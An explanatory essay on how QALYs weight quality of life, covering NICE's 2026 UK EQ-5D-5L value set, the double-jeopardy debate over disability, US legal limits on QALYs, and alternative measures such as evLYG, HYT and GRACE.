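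A score can recover for different reasons. A man who goes deaf may learn to sign, make new friends and change jobs, so that his life is about as good as it was. Another man may mean something different by the same number, because he now compares himself with other patients instead of his old colleagues. A woman who can't leave her flat because her landlord won't install a lift may stop wanting to go out. Her score recovers too, but an agency that took it at face value would conclude that a lift was worth very little to her.

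Response shift is a change in how people judge their own health. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes may lead to suboptimal medical decisions* lists it as one known cause of the gap between patients and the public, and reports signs that the gap is wider for patients in worse health. Response shift still affects the calculation when the public sets the weights, because patients describe their own health. Someone who has lived with pain for years may tick "slight" where she would once have ticked "moderate", and the analyst will then give her the weight for slight pain.

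### The case for each source

*Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review, found 82 articles with arguments on this question. The reviewers sorted the arguments into 16 themes favouring patients' values and 19 favouring the public's.

Supporters of using the public's values argue first that the public pays. Most national guidelines require these values for democratic legitimacy, according to the paper on response shift. The public is also more impartial. Each patient group has a stake in how an agency values its condition, whereas people who don't know which illness they will get have little reason to favour one. Using the public's values is also practical, since the same respondents can value migraine and Parkinson's disease on one scale, which people who have had only one of them would find hard.

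The argument for letting patients set the weights is that health care exists to improve their health, and they know what their condition is like. Its strongest point is that the public may be wrong about the facts. Suppose a taxpayer gives blindness a low weight because he expects to be miserable for forty years. If most blind people are not miserable, paying for the health service does not make his prediction more accurate.

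That argument works well for the man who learned to sign but badly for the woman without a lift. Her low expectations are part of what is wrong with her situation, and an agency that relied on her rating would in effect penalise her for them. One compromise would be to tell members of the public how people adapt to a condition before asking them to value it. Even then, somebody has to find out why the patients' scores recovered, which a rating scale cannot show.

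### Asking the British public again

NICE has preferred the EQ-5D since 2008, and until 2026 it used the weights from the 1993 interviews. Researchers have repeated the exercise twice since 1993 with new respondents, which gives an unusual chance to see what happens when a country revises the weights it uses to make decisions.

The first replacement appeared in 2018 and used answers from 996 people in England, who each did ten time trade-offs and seven choices between pairs of health states. The weights might have affected hundreds of decisions for decades, so the health department commissioned an independent check. Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, reported that 47% of respondents had valued more than a fifth of the states inconsistently, double the rate for the 3-level version. A typical inconsistency was giving a state no higher a value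 than another that was worse in some respect and better in none.

More than half of the respondents said they had difficulty deciding when two lives were equally good. Surprisingly, those respondents gave fewer suspicious answers. The only explanation the reviewers could offer was that these people took the task seriously, while others rushed through it and found it easy.

The reviewers could not run the same checks on the pairwise choices, because no pair contained a state that was clearly better than the other. If some respondents had chosen at random, nobody could have detected it. AI developers who collect comparisons between answers have the same problem unless they include some pairs in which one answer is obviously better.

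Hernandez Alava and colleagues also found faults in the statistical model. Its estimates had not stabilised, and its treatment of the upper limit of 1 gave mild states higher values than respondents had. The team that built the value set defended the model as reasonably representing average preferences in England. NICE, which also had critical reports from four other experts, decided not to use the 2018 weights and recommended a new study with stricter checks.

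For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults from all four UK nations, mostly by video call, and used time trade-offs to value 102 health states. Respondents could point out answers they would reconsider, and the researchers left those out. According to a plain-language summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, the interviews took place from January to September 2023, and independent reviewers assessed the data at five points during the study.

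NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article for the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

**Did the public change its mind?** Problems with anxiety or depression and with usual activities now lower the weight given to a person's health relatively more than they used to, while problems with mobility and self-care lower it relatively less. Pain remains the biggest concern. The weight for the worst possible state has hardly changed, from −0.594 to −0.567, but the average across all the states each version can describe has risen from 0.137 to 0.322. In *Better data for better decisions*, Cooper gives NICE's view that the old data no longer reflect how people think about health and quality of life.

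That is probably part of the explanation, but the researchers changed the questions as well as the respondents. The Office of Health Economics (OHE) notes in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that differences between the two questionnaires and between the interview methods may also have contributed. Two other facts support this. The rejected 2018 weights, which came from a different sample, had also moved up the scale and closer together, and the old formula's flat deduction for any extreme problem had lowered the values of many states. Some of the rise might therefore have happened even if nobody's opinions had changed since 1993.

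### Which treatments gained and lost

Biz and colleagues tested how the new weights would have affected 39 past decisions from 37 NICE appraisals. They replaced the old weights in the economic models behind those decisions and changed nothing else. To convert the weights, they used a survey in which about 50,000 people had filled in both versions of the questionnaire.

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY gained |
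|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Not for cancer, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |
| Not for cancer, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions because the costs stayed the same. If a medicine brings 37% fewer QALYs at the same cost, each QALY costs 1 / 0.63 = 1.59 times as much, so a treatment at £20,000 per QALY gained moves to nearly £32,000. With the new weights, every cancer medicine in the sample did better, while every medicine for other conditions that improved patients' lives without extending them did worse.

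Almost all the weights in these models rose, but the lower ones rose more, which narrowed the gap between being ill and being better. In an invented example, a patient's weight was 0.60 without treatment and 0.80 with it, and the new value set raises these to 0.75 and 0.87. A year of relief used to bring her 0.20 QALYs and now brings 0.12, 40% less, although she feels the same relief. An extra year of life on the treatment used to bring 0.80 QALYs and now brings 0.87. Replacing the public's weights with higher ones from patients would also favour longer life over relief.

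The very worst states are an exception. In *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, Mumford, Candlish and colleagues compared the new weights with converted old ones for all 3,125 states. The new weights were higher for 79.4% of states, with the largest average rise in the middle of the severity range, but the weight for the worst state was 0.041 lower. A drug that moved patients from that state to the middle of the range could therefore be credited with a larger benefit than before. However, trials seldom enrol such patients. Most trial data come from people in mild to moderate states, according to OHE.

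The comparison also showed an advantage of the new value set. Mumford and colleagues looked at 12,500 cases in which one answer on the questionnaire gets one level worse. The converted old weights rose in 11.4% of these cases, which is illogical because the answer had got worse. The new weights never rose.

### What NICE said about the people who lose

In its equality assessment, NICE accepted that the change was "likely to have a disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people whose treatments do not affect how long they live. It also acknowledged that the change could discriminate indirectly, a charge disability organisations had long made against the QALY itself. The medicines that lost value in the sample treat conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea and psoriasis. NICE then reviewed 214 recent appraisals and found 29 more such treatments, including some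 for multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and hearing loss. People with some other disabling conditions, including cancer and pulmonary fibrosis, stand to gain.

NICE went ahead because it considers the new weights more accurate, whatever the condition. It promised to brief its committees on who might lose and to remind them that they can accept other measures where the EQ-5D works badly. It does not expect many patients to lose access to medicines. It cautions that the 59% figure is based on only 11 decisions and that most of those medicines already brought very small QALY gains, so that even a small price cut could greatly reduce the cost per QALY gained.

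This is true of a new medicine that costs only slightly more than the old one. But if a medicine loses 37% of its QALY gain, its extra cost must also fall by 37% to restore the original ratio, and the manufacturer may refuse. Lamb reports that the ABPI reviewed 71 appraisals and concluded that patients could lose some medicines or face restrictions on them. The ABPI has an interest in that conclusion because it represents the companies that would have to cut their prices, but NICE relies on confidential price data that outsiders cannot check.

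Under NICE's April 2026 plan, the new weights apply only to evaluations that start after the change, and NICE will not reopen old recommendations just because the weights are different. A psoriasis drug approved in 2025 would therefore stay recommended, even though an equally good one that NICE starts evaluating in 2027 would face a harder test.

### Asking about one's own life and asking about a budget

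The new value set shifts credit from better quality of life towards longer life, which the people whose answers produced the weights might not have wanted. In a time trade-off, respondents consider only their own lives and are not asked how the health service should divide its money. When researchers do ask that about end-of-life care, many people would put better quality of life ahead of longer life, according to earlier studies and OHE's own research.

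The two sets of answers need not contradict each other. In the interview, a mother with migraines might refuse to give up more than a few months out of ten years to be rid of them, because she wants to see her young children grow up. Her answer would give life with migraines a weight close to that of full health, so an analyst who used it would credit a migraine drug with very few QALYs. Yet if you asked her how to spend a fixed sum, she might well choose to relieve a hundred people's migraines before giving one dying patient three more months. The years in the interview were her own, and keeping them took nothing from anyone else. The budget question makes her think about how many people each option would help, who is worst off and what would be fair.

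People who compare answers for AI developers may face the same ambiguity. If they are told only to pick the better answer, one rater may choose the answer she would like to receive, while another may choose the one she thinks an assistant should give to everyone. The reward model learns from both choices as though the raters had answered the same question.

NICE uses people's answers about their own lives to help decide how to spend a shared budget. One can defend this as a kind of insurance, since people who don't yet know what illnesses they will get might want the health service to spend money as they would spend it on themselves. But the defence depends on respondents considering how likely each illness is, and in a time trade-off they only imagine having it. The defence is also weak for people who are already ill and can no longer insure themselves. NICE partly addresses this concern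 separately, by giving extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions.

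## Does the QALY discriminate against disabled people?

Suppose two people will die this month without a new drug, which would give either of them ten more years. The first would spend those years in full health. The second has a permanent disability and a health weight of 0.6. Saving the first person brings 10 × 1.0 = 10 QALYs, and saving the second brings 10 × 0.6 = 6. If the drug costs £150,000 per patient, the cost per QALY gained is £15,000 for the first person and £25,000 for the second. A health system that applied a threshold of £20,000 per QALY to each of them would save only the person without the disability.

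Agencies normally appraise a drug for everyone with a given condition, not for one patient at a time, so a disabled woman with pneumonia gets the same antibiotic as anyone else. The arithmetic matters most when nearly everyone with the condition is disabled. A drug that gave ten more years to people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, would have to be cheaper than one that gave ten years to people who were otherwise well.

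Critics object that a QALY calculation gives less value to an extra year of life if the person who would live it is disabled. Both sides agree that it does, but they disagree about whether this is unjust.

Critics often conflate this charge with two other complaints. The first is that the weights reflect the prejudices of healthy people who have never lived with the condition. Better surveys might fix that, but even if disabled people had chosen the 0.6, their ten years would still count as 6. The second is that treatments which improve disabled people's lives without extending them score too low. NICE accepted that this might happen to some patients under its 2026 weights. Raising the weight makes a disabled person's extra years count for more but relief from the disability count for less, so it cannot answer both complaints.

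### Double jeopardy

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, made the best-known version of this charge. Harris, a philosopher, accepted using QALYs to choose between two treatments for the same patient. If she would rather have one healthy year than three in severe discomfort, she should get the treatment that gives her the healthy year. But he objected to using QALYs to choose between patients, because her preference about her own life doesn't commit her to agreeing that someone else should get a healthy year while she dies.

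Harris imagined seven people who will all die without treatment. Treatment would give six of them one more year each. It would give the seventh, George, seven more years, but his operation costs five times as much as each of the others. Treating George therefore gains seven years for the price of five operations, while treating the other six people gains six years for the price of six. Maximising QALYs means treating George, and Harris thought that this gave no value at all to the other six people's lives.

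Harris's argument about disability concerns an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia and another patient who would recover completely but die after about five years. Both want equally strongly to go on living. If the paraplegic patient's life amounts to fewer QALYs, she loses her claim to treatment because of the injury she has already suffered, which Harris called double jeopardy.

Harris's own rule was that each life counts for one, so a health service should save as many lives as it can, not as many life-years. Under this rule, a patient who would gain one year has the same claim as a patient who would gain forty. Harris made an exception only for very short reprieves, of hours or days, and even then wanted the patient to judge whether the time was worth having. Most later critics of the QALY want to count a disabled person's years equally, but unlike Harris, they still want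 to count years.

*Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (Singer, McKie and colleagues, 1995) defended the QALY by appealing to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing who in it they will be. Someone with an equal chance of being either of the two people described at the start can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5 QALYs from a rule that saves the person in full health and 0.5 × 6 = 3 from a rule that saves the disabled person. A self-interested chooser who wants as much good life as possible would pick the first rule.

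Harris rejected both the appeal to the veil and the assumption that not all lives are of equal value, and Singer and colleagues answered him in a 1996 rejoinder, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*. The veil argument seems to me less conclusive than its users hope. The calculation works only for someone who cares only about expected QALYs. Someone who also dreaded being left to die because of a disability might prefer to toss a coin, even though this would lower their expected QALYs by one. Like the insurance defence of NICE's method, the veil argument also offers little to someone who is already disabled.

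*The Double Jeopardy Objection to QALYs* (2014) gives a shorter reply that doesn't rely on the veil. It argues that a policy of helping the people who would benefit most is not unfair to those who would benefit less. If a condition can't be improved much, on this view, the right thing to be angry at is the world rather than the policy. But this reply assumes that ten years of life benefit a disabled person less. Harris holds that a life's value is overwhelmingly its value to the person living it, and that someone who dies loses everything she has, however a survey would rate her quality of life. I think the central disagreement is over how to measure the benefit of survival. The figures of 10 and 6 will seem reasonable to people who measure it by the quality of the years, but not to those who measure it by what the patient stands to lose.

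### When saving a life counts as a loss

Negative weights make the problem worse. Schneider (2020), in *The QALY is ableist*, imagines a woman whose health has a weight of −0.1. She has ten years to live, and a free new treatment would give her twenty.

QALYs gained = (20 × −0.1) − (10 × −0.1) = −1

At a threshold of £20,000, an analyst could not recommend the treatment unless it saved the health service more than £20,000, even if the woman enjoyed her life and badly wanted the extra ten years.

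The usual defences of the QALY don't help here, because nobody else would gain from refusing her treatment, so there is no larger benefit to prefer. Schneider adds that patients can generally refuse life-prolonging treatment, so those who accept it show that they would rather be alive. He concedes that the public may have a say in how much to spend on her, but thinks it isn't entitled to decide that her survival is a harm.

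Under the old UK value set, 84 of the 243 states had negative weights, and Schneider calculated that about one English adult in twenty was living in one of them. The 2026 weights are higher for most states, so that share should now be lower. Japan's value set had 6 negative states and Singapore's had 144. Schneider also cites a Swedish study in which some 45,000 people valued their own health. Its value set had no negative weights, and its worst state had a weight of 0.340, against −0.594 in the UK. Using patients' weights would therefore answer this form of the charge, at least in Sweden, though a year at 0.340 would still count for about a third of a year in full health.

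### Oregon's list

The charge of discrimination first decided a major policy in the United States. Around 1990, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line. To pay for this, the state ranked medical services from most to least worthwhile and proposed to cover only those above a cutoff set by the budget. It based the rankings partly on a telephone survey in which residents rated the quality of life in various states of health.

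Oregon needed federal permission, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused on 3 August 1992, a month after the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) took effect. In its letter and legal analysis, HHS (1992) found considerable evidence that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's.

The department objected mainly to the telephone survey, which it thought "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". It cited research in which people without a disability rated life with that disability lower than people who had it. Oregon's own commission had noticed the same pattern in its data. The state's lawyers answered that the survey had only a limited effect on the final list, but Oregon's statistics suggested a larger effect. When analysts replaced every survey value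 with a constant 0.5, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places, more than 50 moved at least 50 places, and one moved 161.

A better survey would have answered that objection, but HHS also objected to adjustments that the commissioners had made by hand to reflect "quality of life" and "ability to function", because these favoured treatments that restored people to full health and independence. It told Oregon that no method could intentionally ration care by associating quality of life with disability. On that reading, the weights would be unlawful even if they were accurate rather than prejudiced.

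HHS also raised objections unrelated to the weights. Oregon planned to fund liver transplants for cirrhosis (line 366 of its list), but not when alcohol had caused the cirrhosis (line 690). HHS saw no medical reason for the difference and treated it as a decision based on alcoholism, a disabling condition. The state could still consider the cost of a procedure and other factors that did not take disability into account.

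Oregon's governor, Barbara Roberts, attacked the decision in the *New York Times*. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, replied there that he strongly supported the wider coverage, but that many disability organisations had written to him to oppose the plan. He added that someone would certainly have sued Oregon if he had approved it. Oregon then revised its ranking, and the new Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993 on condition that the state made further changes, which the law review article *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA* examines in detail. Oregon kept its ranked list and the wider coverage, but had to give up its survey of how good people's lives were.

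### What American law forbids

Congress wrote a version of the 1992 objection into the Affordable Care Act of 2010. In certain federal programmes, Section 1182 restricts the use of dollars per QALY, or any "similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability", in decisions on coverage, payment and incentives. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, has a similar clause. According to *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024), the clause forbids officials to use evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's.

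In November 2019, the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, published a report opposing the use of QALYs. When Oregon's Medicaid waiver came up for renewal, the council's chairman asked federal officials to revive the 1992 policy and reject any waiver that relied on QALYs or a similar measure to restrict disabled people's access to the most effective drugs (Gallegos 2022, *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services*).

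In May 2024, HHS issued a rule that covers everyone who receives its money, including state Medicaid agencies and most hospitals. Under section 84.57, they may not use a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability in order to deny disabled people a service or give them an unequal chance of getting it. The scope of the section is narrower than many accounts suggest, and HHS (2024) explained it in answers to public comments:

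- The rule does not ban the QALY outright. The department declined to name any method as permitted or forbidden, because that depends on how somebody uses it.
- Researchers may go on using QALYs. But a Medicaid agency that finds several possible prices for a drug in a research paper should use those that come from methods without the discount, and may break the rule if it uses the others.
- It is no defence that the QALY was only one step in a decision, or that other parts of the method favour disabled people.
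- The department refused to require weights from patients. One commenter had pointed out that relying on patients alone might undervalue treatments.

The section is about extending life. If an agency assesses a migraine drug using a measure without that discount, it probably doesn't violate the section, even if people with migraine think the drug's score is too low. Other parts of the rule could still apply, such as a ban on decisions based on the belief that a disabled life is not worth living.

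Commenters also raised AI, and one, a state attorney general, worried that section 84.57 might accidentally protect organisations whose algorithms discriminate in some other way. HHS replied that complying with one section does not excuse breaking another, and that the law against disability discrimination already covers algorithms and AI. It gave an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when states and hospitals planned how to ration intensive care. Many of their clinical algorithms excluded patients with certain disabilities or counted their prospects of long-term survival against them. A hospital that trained an AI system to maximise expected QALYs would presumably violate section 84.57, just as it would with a written formula, if the system gave beds to other patients because a disabled patient's extra years scored less.

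In 2024, Oregon banned the use of QALYs in its list of services. In *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, Terdal (2024) sent legislators the 1992 letter as evidence. He had worked on the issue as a volunteer and as a researcher under contract to the National Council on Disability.

**The challenge to the federal rule.** Seventeen states sued in September 2024 to overturn the whole rule. Five remained when the federal government settled the case, *Texas v. Kennedy*. Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) asked the judge to strike out only the provisions on integration, which told states to serve disabled people in the community where appropriate instead of in institutions. He did so on 23 September 2026. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) describes the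 settlement as a reversal of nearly fifty years of federal policy. But the motion does not list section 84.57, and DREDF, a disability rights organisation that followed the case, confirms that the rest of the 2024 rule still stands. The states could bring their other claims again in a new case.

**Prices from countries that use QALYs.** A newer dispute concerns Medicare, which insures older people and some disabled people. Under a final rule described in CMS's *GLOBE (Global Benchmark for Efficient Drug Pricing) Model*, Medicare will charge manufacturers a rebate on certain drugs given in clinics, such as cancer therapies, if their US prices exceed those in economically comparable countries. The model starts on 1 January 2027. FDA Law Blog's *MFN Drug Pricing Update* lists the 19 countries in the proposal, including the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands, where agencies take QALYs into account.

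Opponents of such benchmarks argue that they bring in the QALY indirectly, since a company may have cut its English price to satisfy NICE. They are partly right, because NICE's new weights could in principle lower what Medicare pays for a drug even though no American official would have used a QALY. But a foreign price also reflects the country's income, its bargaining power and any competing drugs, and Germany, which is also on the list, does not rely on QALYs to set prices. In 2024, HHS warned state agencies that a result derived from a discriminatory method does not become acceptable because somebody else calculated it. That warning makes the benchmark harder to defend in principle, but does not by itself make it unlawful, because it applied to organisations the department funds and not to the department's own pricing.

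### Who pays for the campaign, and what economists reply

Drug companies have an interest in this argument, because a threshold for the cost per QALY gained limits what they can charge. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care, which has led much of the American campaign against QALYs, has had drug industry funding. But its chairman, Tony Coelho, is a former congressman with epilepsy who was a main sponsor of the ADA, so it would be wrong to treat the group as only a front for industry. Other critics have different backers. The National Council on Disability is a public body, and DREDF credits the Puffin Foundation for supporting its pages on the Texas case. Who now pays to repeat Harris's argument also has no bearing on whether it is right. Industry funding is a better reason for suspicion when a group opposes every method of comparing a drug's benefits with its price, including those without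 the discount.

Health economists reply that abolishing the QALY would hurt the disabled people this is meant to protect. Gallegos mentions a 2021 letter to Massachusetts legislators in which economists at Tufts University claimed that QALYs help disabled people and that a proposed ban would rule out all cost-effectiveness analysis. He answered that these claims were inconsistent with his council's research. Commenters on the 2024 rule pointed out that an agency that counted only years of life would give no value to a treatment that improved a disabled person's health without lengthening her life. If such a treatment raised her weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, the QALY would count a gain of 10 × 0.2 = 2.

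HHS accepted this comparison but denied that it settled anything, because agencies can use methods other than counting years. It also held that a benefit to disabled people in one part of a calculation does not justify discrimination in another. I think the economists are right that the QALY is better for many disabled patients than a plain count of years, and HHS is right that this does not answer the objection of a person whose ten years count as six. To know how much the discount matters in practice, one would have to count the decisions that change when an agency removes it, which neither the arithmetic nor the legal argument does.

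### Counting every added year in full

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, or ICER, is an American non-profit organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. Alongside QALYs it reports a measure called equal value of life years gained, which counts each added year of life as 1, however ill the patient is. For a drug that extends life, the formula is:

Equal value of life years gained = added years + (years the patient would have lived anyway × gain in weight)

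Health years in total, a later proposal by the economist Anirban Basu and colleagues, also counts added years in full, but it credits better health during the added years as well:

Health years in total gained = added years + (all years with the new treatment × gain in weight)

Take a patient who would live five years at a weight of 0.6, and a drug that would give her eight years at 0.7.

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
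|---|---|---|
| QALYs | (8 × 0.7) − (5 × 0.6) | 2.6 |
| Equal value of life years gained | 3 + (5 × 0.1) | 3.5 |
| Health years in total | 3 + (8 × 0.1) | 3.8 |

If a drug does not extend life, both alternatives give the same answer as the QALY, so neither helps the migraine patient or anyone else who complains that relief scores too low. Their advantage is legal as well as moral, since a Medicaid agency could probably use the equal-value figure in an ICER report but might not risk using the QALY figure beside it.

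In the earlier case, where people will die at once without treatment, a third possibility is a treatment that both saves the disabled person's life and cures the disability.

| What the treatment does | QALYs | Equal value of life years gained | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives ten years to someone in full health | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gives ten years to someone at 0.6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
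| Gives ten years to someone at 0.6 and cures the disability | 10 | 10 | 14 |

The bottom row exposes a conflict between four principles that all look reasonable:

- Ten added years are worth 10 at any level of health.
- Raising someone's weight from 0.6 to 1.0 for ten years is worth 4.
- The value of saving and curing a person is the sum of the two.
- If two people would otherwise die now and both get ten years in full health, they gain the same amount.

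The first three principles imply that saving and curing the disabled person is worth 10 + 4 = 14, while saving the person in full health is worth 10. The last principle requires these values to be equal, because each person goes from certain death to ten healthy years. No measure can therefore satisfy all four principles.

The QALY violates the principle that added years count the same at any level of health, but this lets the other values add up. Saving the disabled person is worth 6 QALYs, the cure is worth 4, and doing both is worth 10.

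Under equal value of life years gained, the credits for two successive treatments can add up to more than the credit for one treatment with the same combined effect. Suppose one company sells a drug that saves the lives of people with the disability without curing it, and once doctors use it routinely, a second company sells a cure. The first drug gets a credit of 10 and the second a credit of 4, but a single drug that did both from the start would get only 10. If a patient would otherwise have died, the measure gives the same credit to a drug that restores her to full health as to one that saves her but leaves her disabled.

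Health years in total gives up the principle that the same rescue is worth the same to everyone. With one dose left, a hospital using this measure would save a disabled person whom the dose would also cure, with a score of 14, before a person in full health, with a score of 10, although either would live the same ten healthy years. The extra 4 comes from comparing the disabled person's health after the cure with the health she would have had if she had somehow survived without it. It isn't compensation for years she has already spent with a disability, though one might defend her priority that way.

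### Stranger results

The alternatives also have problems less related to disability. Health years in total multiplies differences in quality by the longest survival among the treatments being compared. Suppose treatment A gives eight years at a quality of 0.5 and treatment B gives six years at 0.7. A is ahead by two years and loses 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 on quality, so it wins by 0.4. Adding a third treatment that gives twelve years at 0.1 reverses the order of A and B, even though the new treatment ranks last. A is still ahead by two years but now loses 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 on quality, so B wins by 0.4.

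Paulden and colleagues raised this type of objection, among others, in a paper that ISPOR's *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total* summarises, and advised agencies to avoid both alternatives. A response, *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, accepts that health years in total can break the rule about irrelevant options, but argues that the critics singled out one property of choice theory. Its title suggests that the theory may be a poor guide to what patients want. That is a fair point about theories of individual choice, but it is less persuasive for a public agency, which has to explain to the makers of A why they lost to B because of a treatment that came last.

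Lakdawalla and Doctor find a different fault in equal value of life years gained. They argue that a new treatment should not look more valuable because the existing one gets better at keeping people alive. The measure can break this rule because it switches to the QALY formula once the new treatment no longer extends life. In an invented two-year example, everyone on the new drug is alive in the first year, at a weight of 0.9, and half are alive in the second, at 0.4. On the old drug, 80% are alive in the first year and 69% in the second, at a weight of 0.5 in both years. The new drug's gain is 0.26. If second-year survival on the old drug rises to 70%, total survival is the same on both drugs, so the measure switches to the QALY formula and the gain rises to 0.35.

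They prefer GRACE, the generalisation of the QALY that Lakdawalla helped to develop. It compares the value of a patient's health with its value before the illness. In its simplest form, which treats the health weight itself as the measure of value, each added year counts as:

weight during the added year / weight before the illness

For someone whose permanent disability had already put them at 0.6, an added year is worth 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so ten years count as 10. Lakdawalla and Doctor don't claim that GRACE avoids discrimination in every case, and Harris's accident victim shows why. She was in full health before the accident, so if paraplegia puts her at 0.6, each added year counts as 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6, and her ten years count as 6 again. She might want to live just as much as someone who has had the same injury for years, but her claim would be only 60% as large. Saving and curing the person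 with the older disability would count as 10 × 1.0 / 0.6 = 16.7.

### Alice and Beth

Beckstead and Ord argue in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* that no formula can avoid all these problems. In their example, Alice and Beth are both 20 and have a disease that will soon kill them, but there are only enough resources to treat one. They give blindness a weight of 0.5.

| Option | Who lives | QALYs | Years of life |
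|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice, for 45 years, blind | 22.5 | 45 |
| Y | Beth, for 60 years, blind | 30 | 60 |
| Z | Beth, for 35 years, in full health | 35 | 35 |

After much thought, Beth strongly prefers Z to Y. Choosing X over Y seems perverse, since both women would be blind and Beth would live 15 years longer. Choosing Y over Z would override Beth's wishes about her own life and help nobody. Choosing Z over X would mean saving Beth, even though Alice would live longer, because Alice would be blind, and this is the discrimination that critics of the QALY object to. But anyone who avoids all three choices has to prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, which is circular. Starting from X, such a person would pay a penny for each switch and end up back at X with less money.

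Ranking by QALYs puts Z first, which discriminates against Alice. Counting all added years equally puts Y first, so Beth lives blind for 60 years when she would rather have had 35 with her sight. Lakdawalla and Doctor cite a general proof that a ranking based on equal value of life years can put one policy first even when everyone prefers another.

Beckstead and Ord also consider a rule that gives the right to treatment to whoever could gain the most years and then lets that person choose. With all three options available, Beth has the right because Y would give her the most years, but she chooses Z. Now suppose the vial for Y breaks just before her injection. Nobody was going to use it, but without it Alice could gain the most years, so the doctor must treat Alice instead. Lotteries don't help either, because the chances that each option should get form the same circle.

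Beckstead and Ord conclude that discrimination and circular preferences are the two results that people are most likely to accept, and that the QALY compares well with its rivals. Their argument proves that every ranking has a drawback, but not that disabled people should bear it. How bad circular preferences would be depends on who is choosing, and Beckstead and Ord think nobody is likely to exploit such preferences in practice. A committee that makes a few dozen decisions a year could count everybody's added years equally, let patients choose between treatments, and perhaps never meet a case like Alice and Beth's. An automated system that compared millions of options would be much more likely to encounter one.

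## How do health systems keep the number from deciding alone?

NICE's committees start from a cost per QALY gained, but they can adjust the QALYs, allow for benefits that the QALY misses, or distrust a favourable figure that rests on weak evidence. Other parts of the decision are fixed before a committee meets, including the cost-per-QALY threshold, the extra weight for severe conditions and the rate at which future health is discounted. Ministers now control the threshold, which they raised in 2026 as part of a trade deal.

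### From a company's evidence to a decision

A drug's manufacturer sends NICE its trial results and an economic model. An independent academic group checks both and often reruns the model with less favourable assumptions. A committee of clinicians, economists and lay members then hears from patients and specialists and decides which assumptions it finds credible. If the committee is inclined to reject the drug, NICE publishes a draft decision with its reasons and invites comments. The process takes about a year, which NICE and NHS England hope to halve for promising medicines, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pilots shorter NICE appraisal for new medicines* (2026).

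A drug that works better and costs less than existing treatment does not need to be judged against the threshold. For other drugs, NICE used a threshold range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained for over two decades. Dawoud, Raad and colleagues explain in *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) that committees recommended drugs below £20,000 and did not consider those above £30,000 cost-effective. For drugs in between, committees also considered how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the drug was.

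In July 2024, NICE refused trastuzumab deruxtecan (Enhertu) for HER2-low advanced breast cancer. In the main trial, median survival was 23.4 months on the drug and 16.8 months on chemotherapy. NICE's committee accepted that the drug extended life and multiplied its QALYs by 1.2 because the disease was severe, but still found the cost per QALY gained too high. NICE published a negative final draft in March 2024, and further talks about the price failed. Scotland's separate medicines body had accepted the drug in December 2023. Outsiders cannot redo NICE's calculation because the manufacturers' discount is confidential.

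Companies, patient groups and professional bodies that take part in an appraisal can appeal before NICE issues final guidance. They have to argue that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached a conclusion that was unreasonable given the evidence. If an appeal panel upholds a complaint, it normally sends the case back to the committee, and it does not set a price itself. A charity might therefore win by showing that the committee ignored its evidence, but not merely by showing that the drug works.

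### Extra weight for severe conditions

The 1.2 in the breast cancer case came from the severity modifier, which NICE introduced in 2022. It depends on how many future QALYs patients lose to their condition under current treatment:

Absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the condition − QALYs expected with it

Proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall / QALYs expected without the condition

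NICE multiplies a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 if patients' absolute shortfall is at least 12 QALYs or their proportional shortfall is at least 85%. The multiplier rises to 1.7 at 18 QALYs or 95%. These hypothetical patients show why NICE uses both tests.

| Patient | QALYs expected without the condition | QALYs expected with it | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
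| Aged 80, advanced cancer | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Aged 30, disabling chronic disease | 20 | 7 | 13 | 65% | 1.2 |
| Aged 30, advanced cancer | 20 | 0.8 | 19.2 | 96% | 1.7 |
| Aged 30, migraine | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20% | 1 |

The 80-year-old could never pass the absolute test, because she had only 6 QALYs to lose. The proportional test would miss the 30-year-old with a chronic disease, who may live for decades in poor health.

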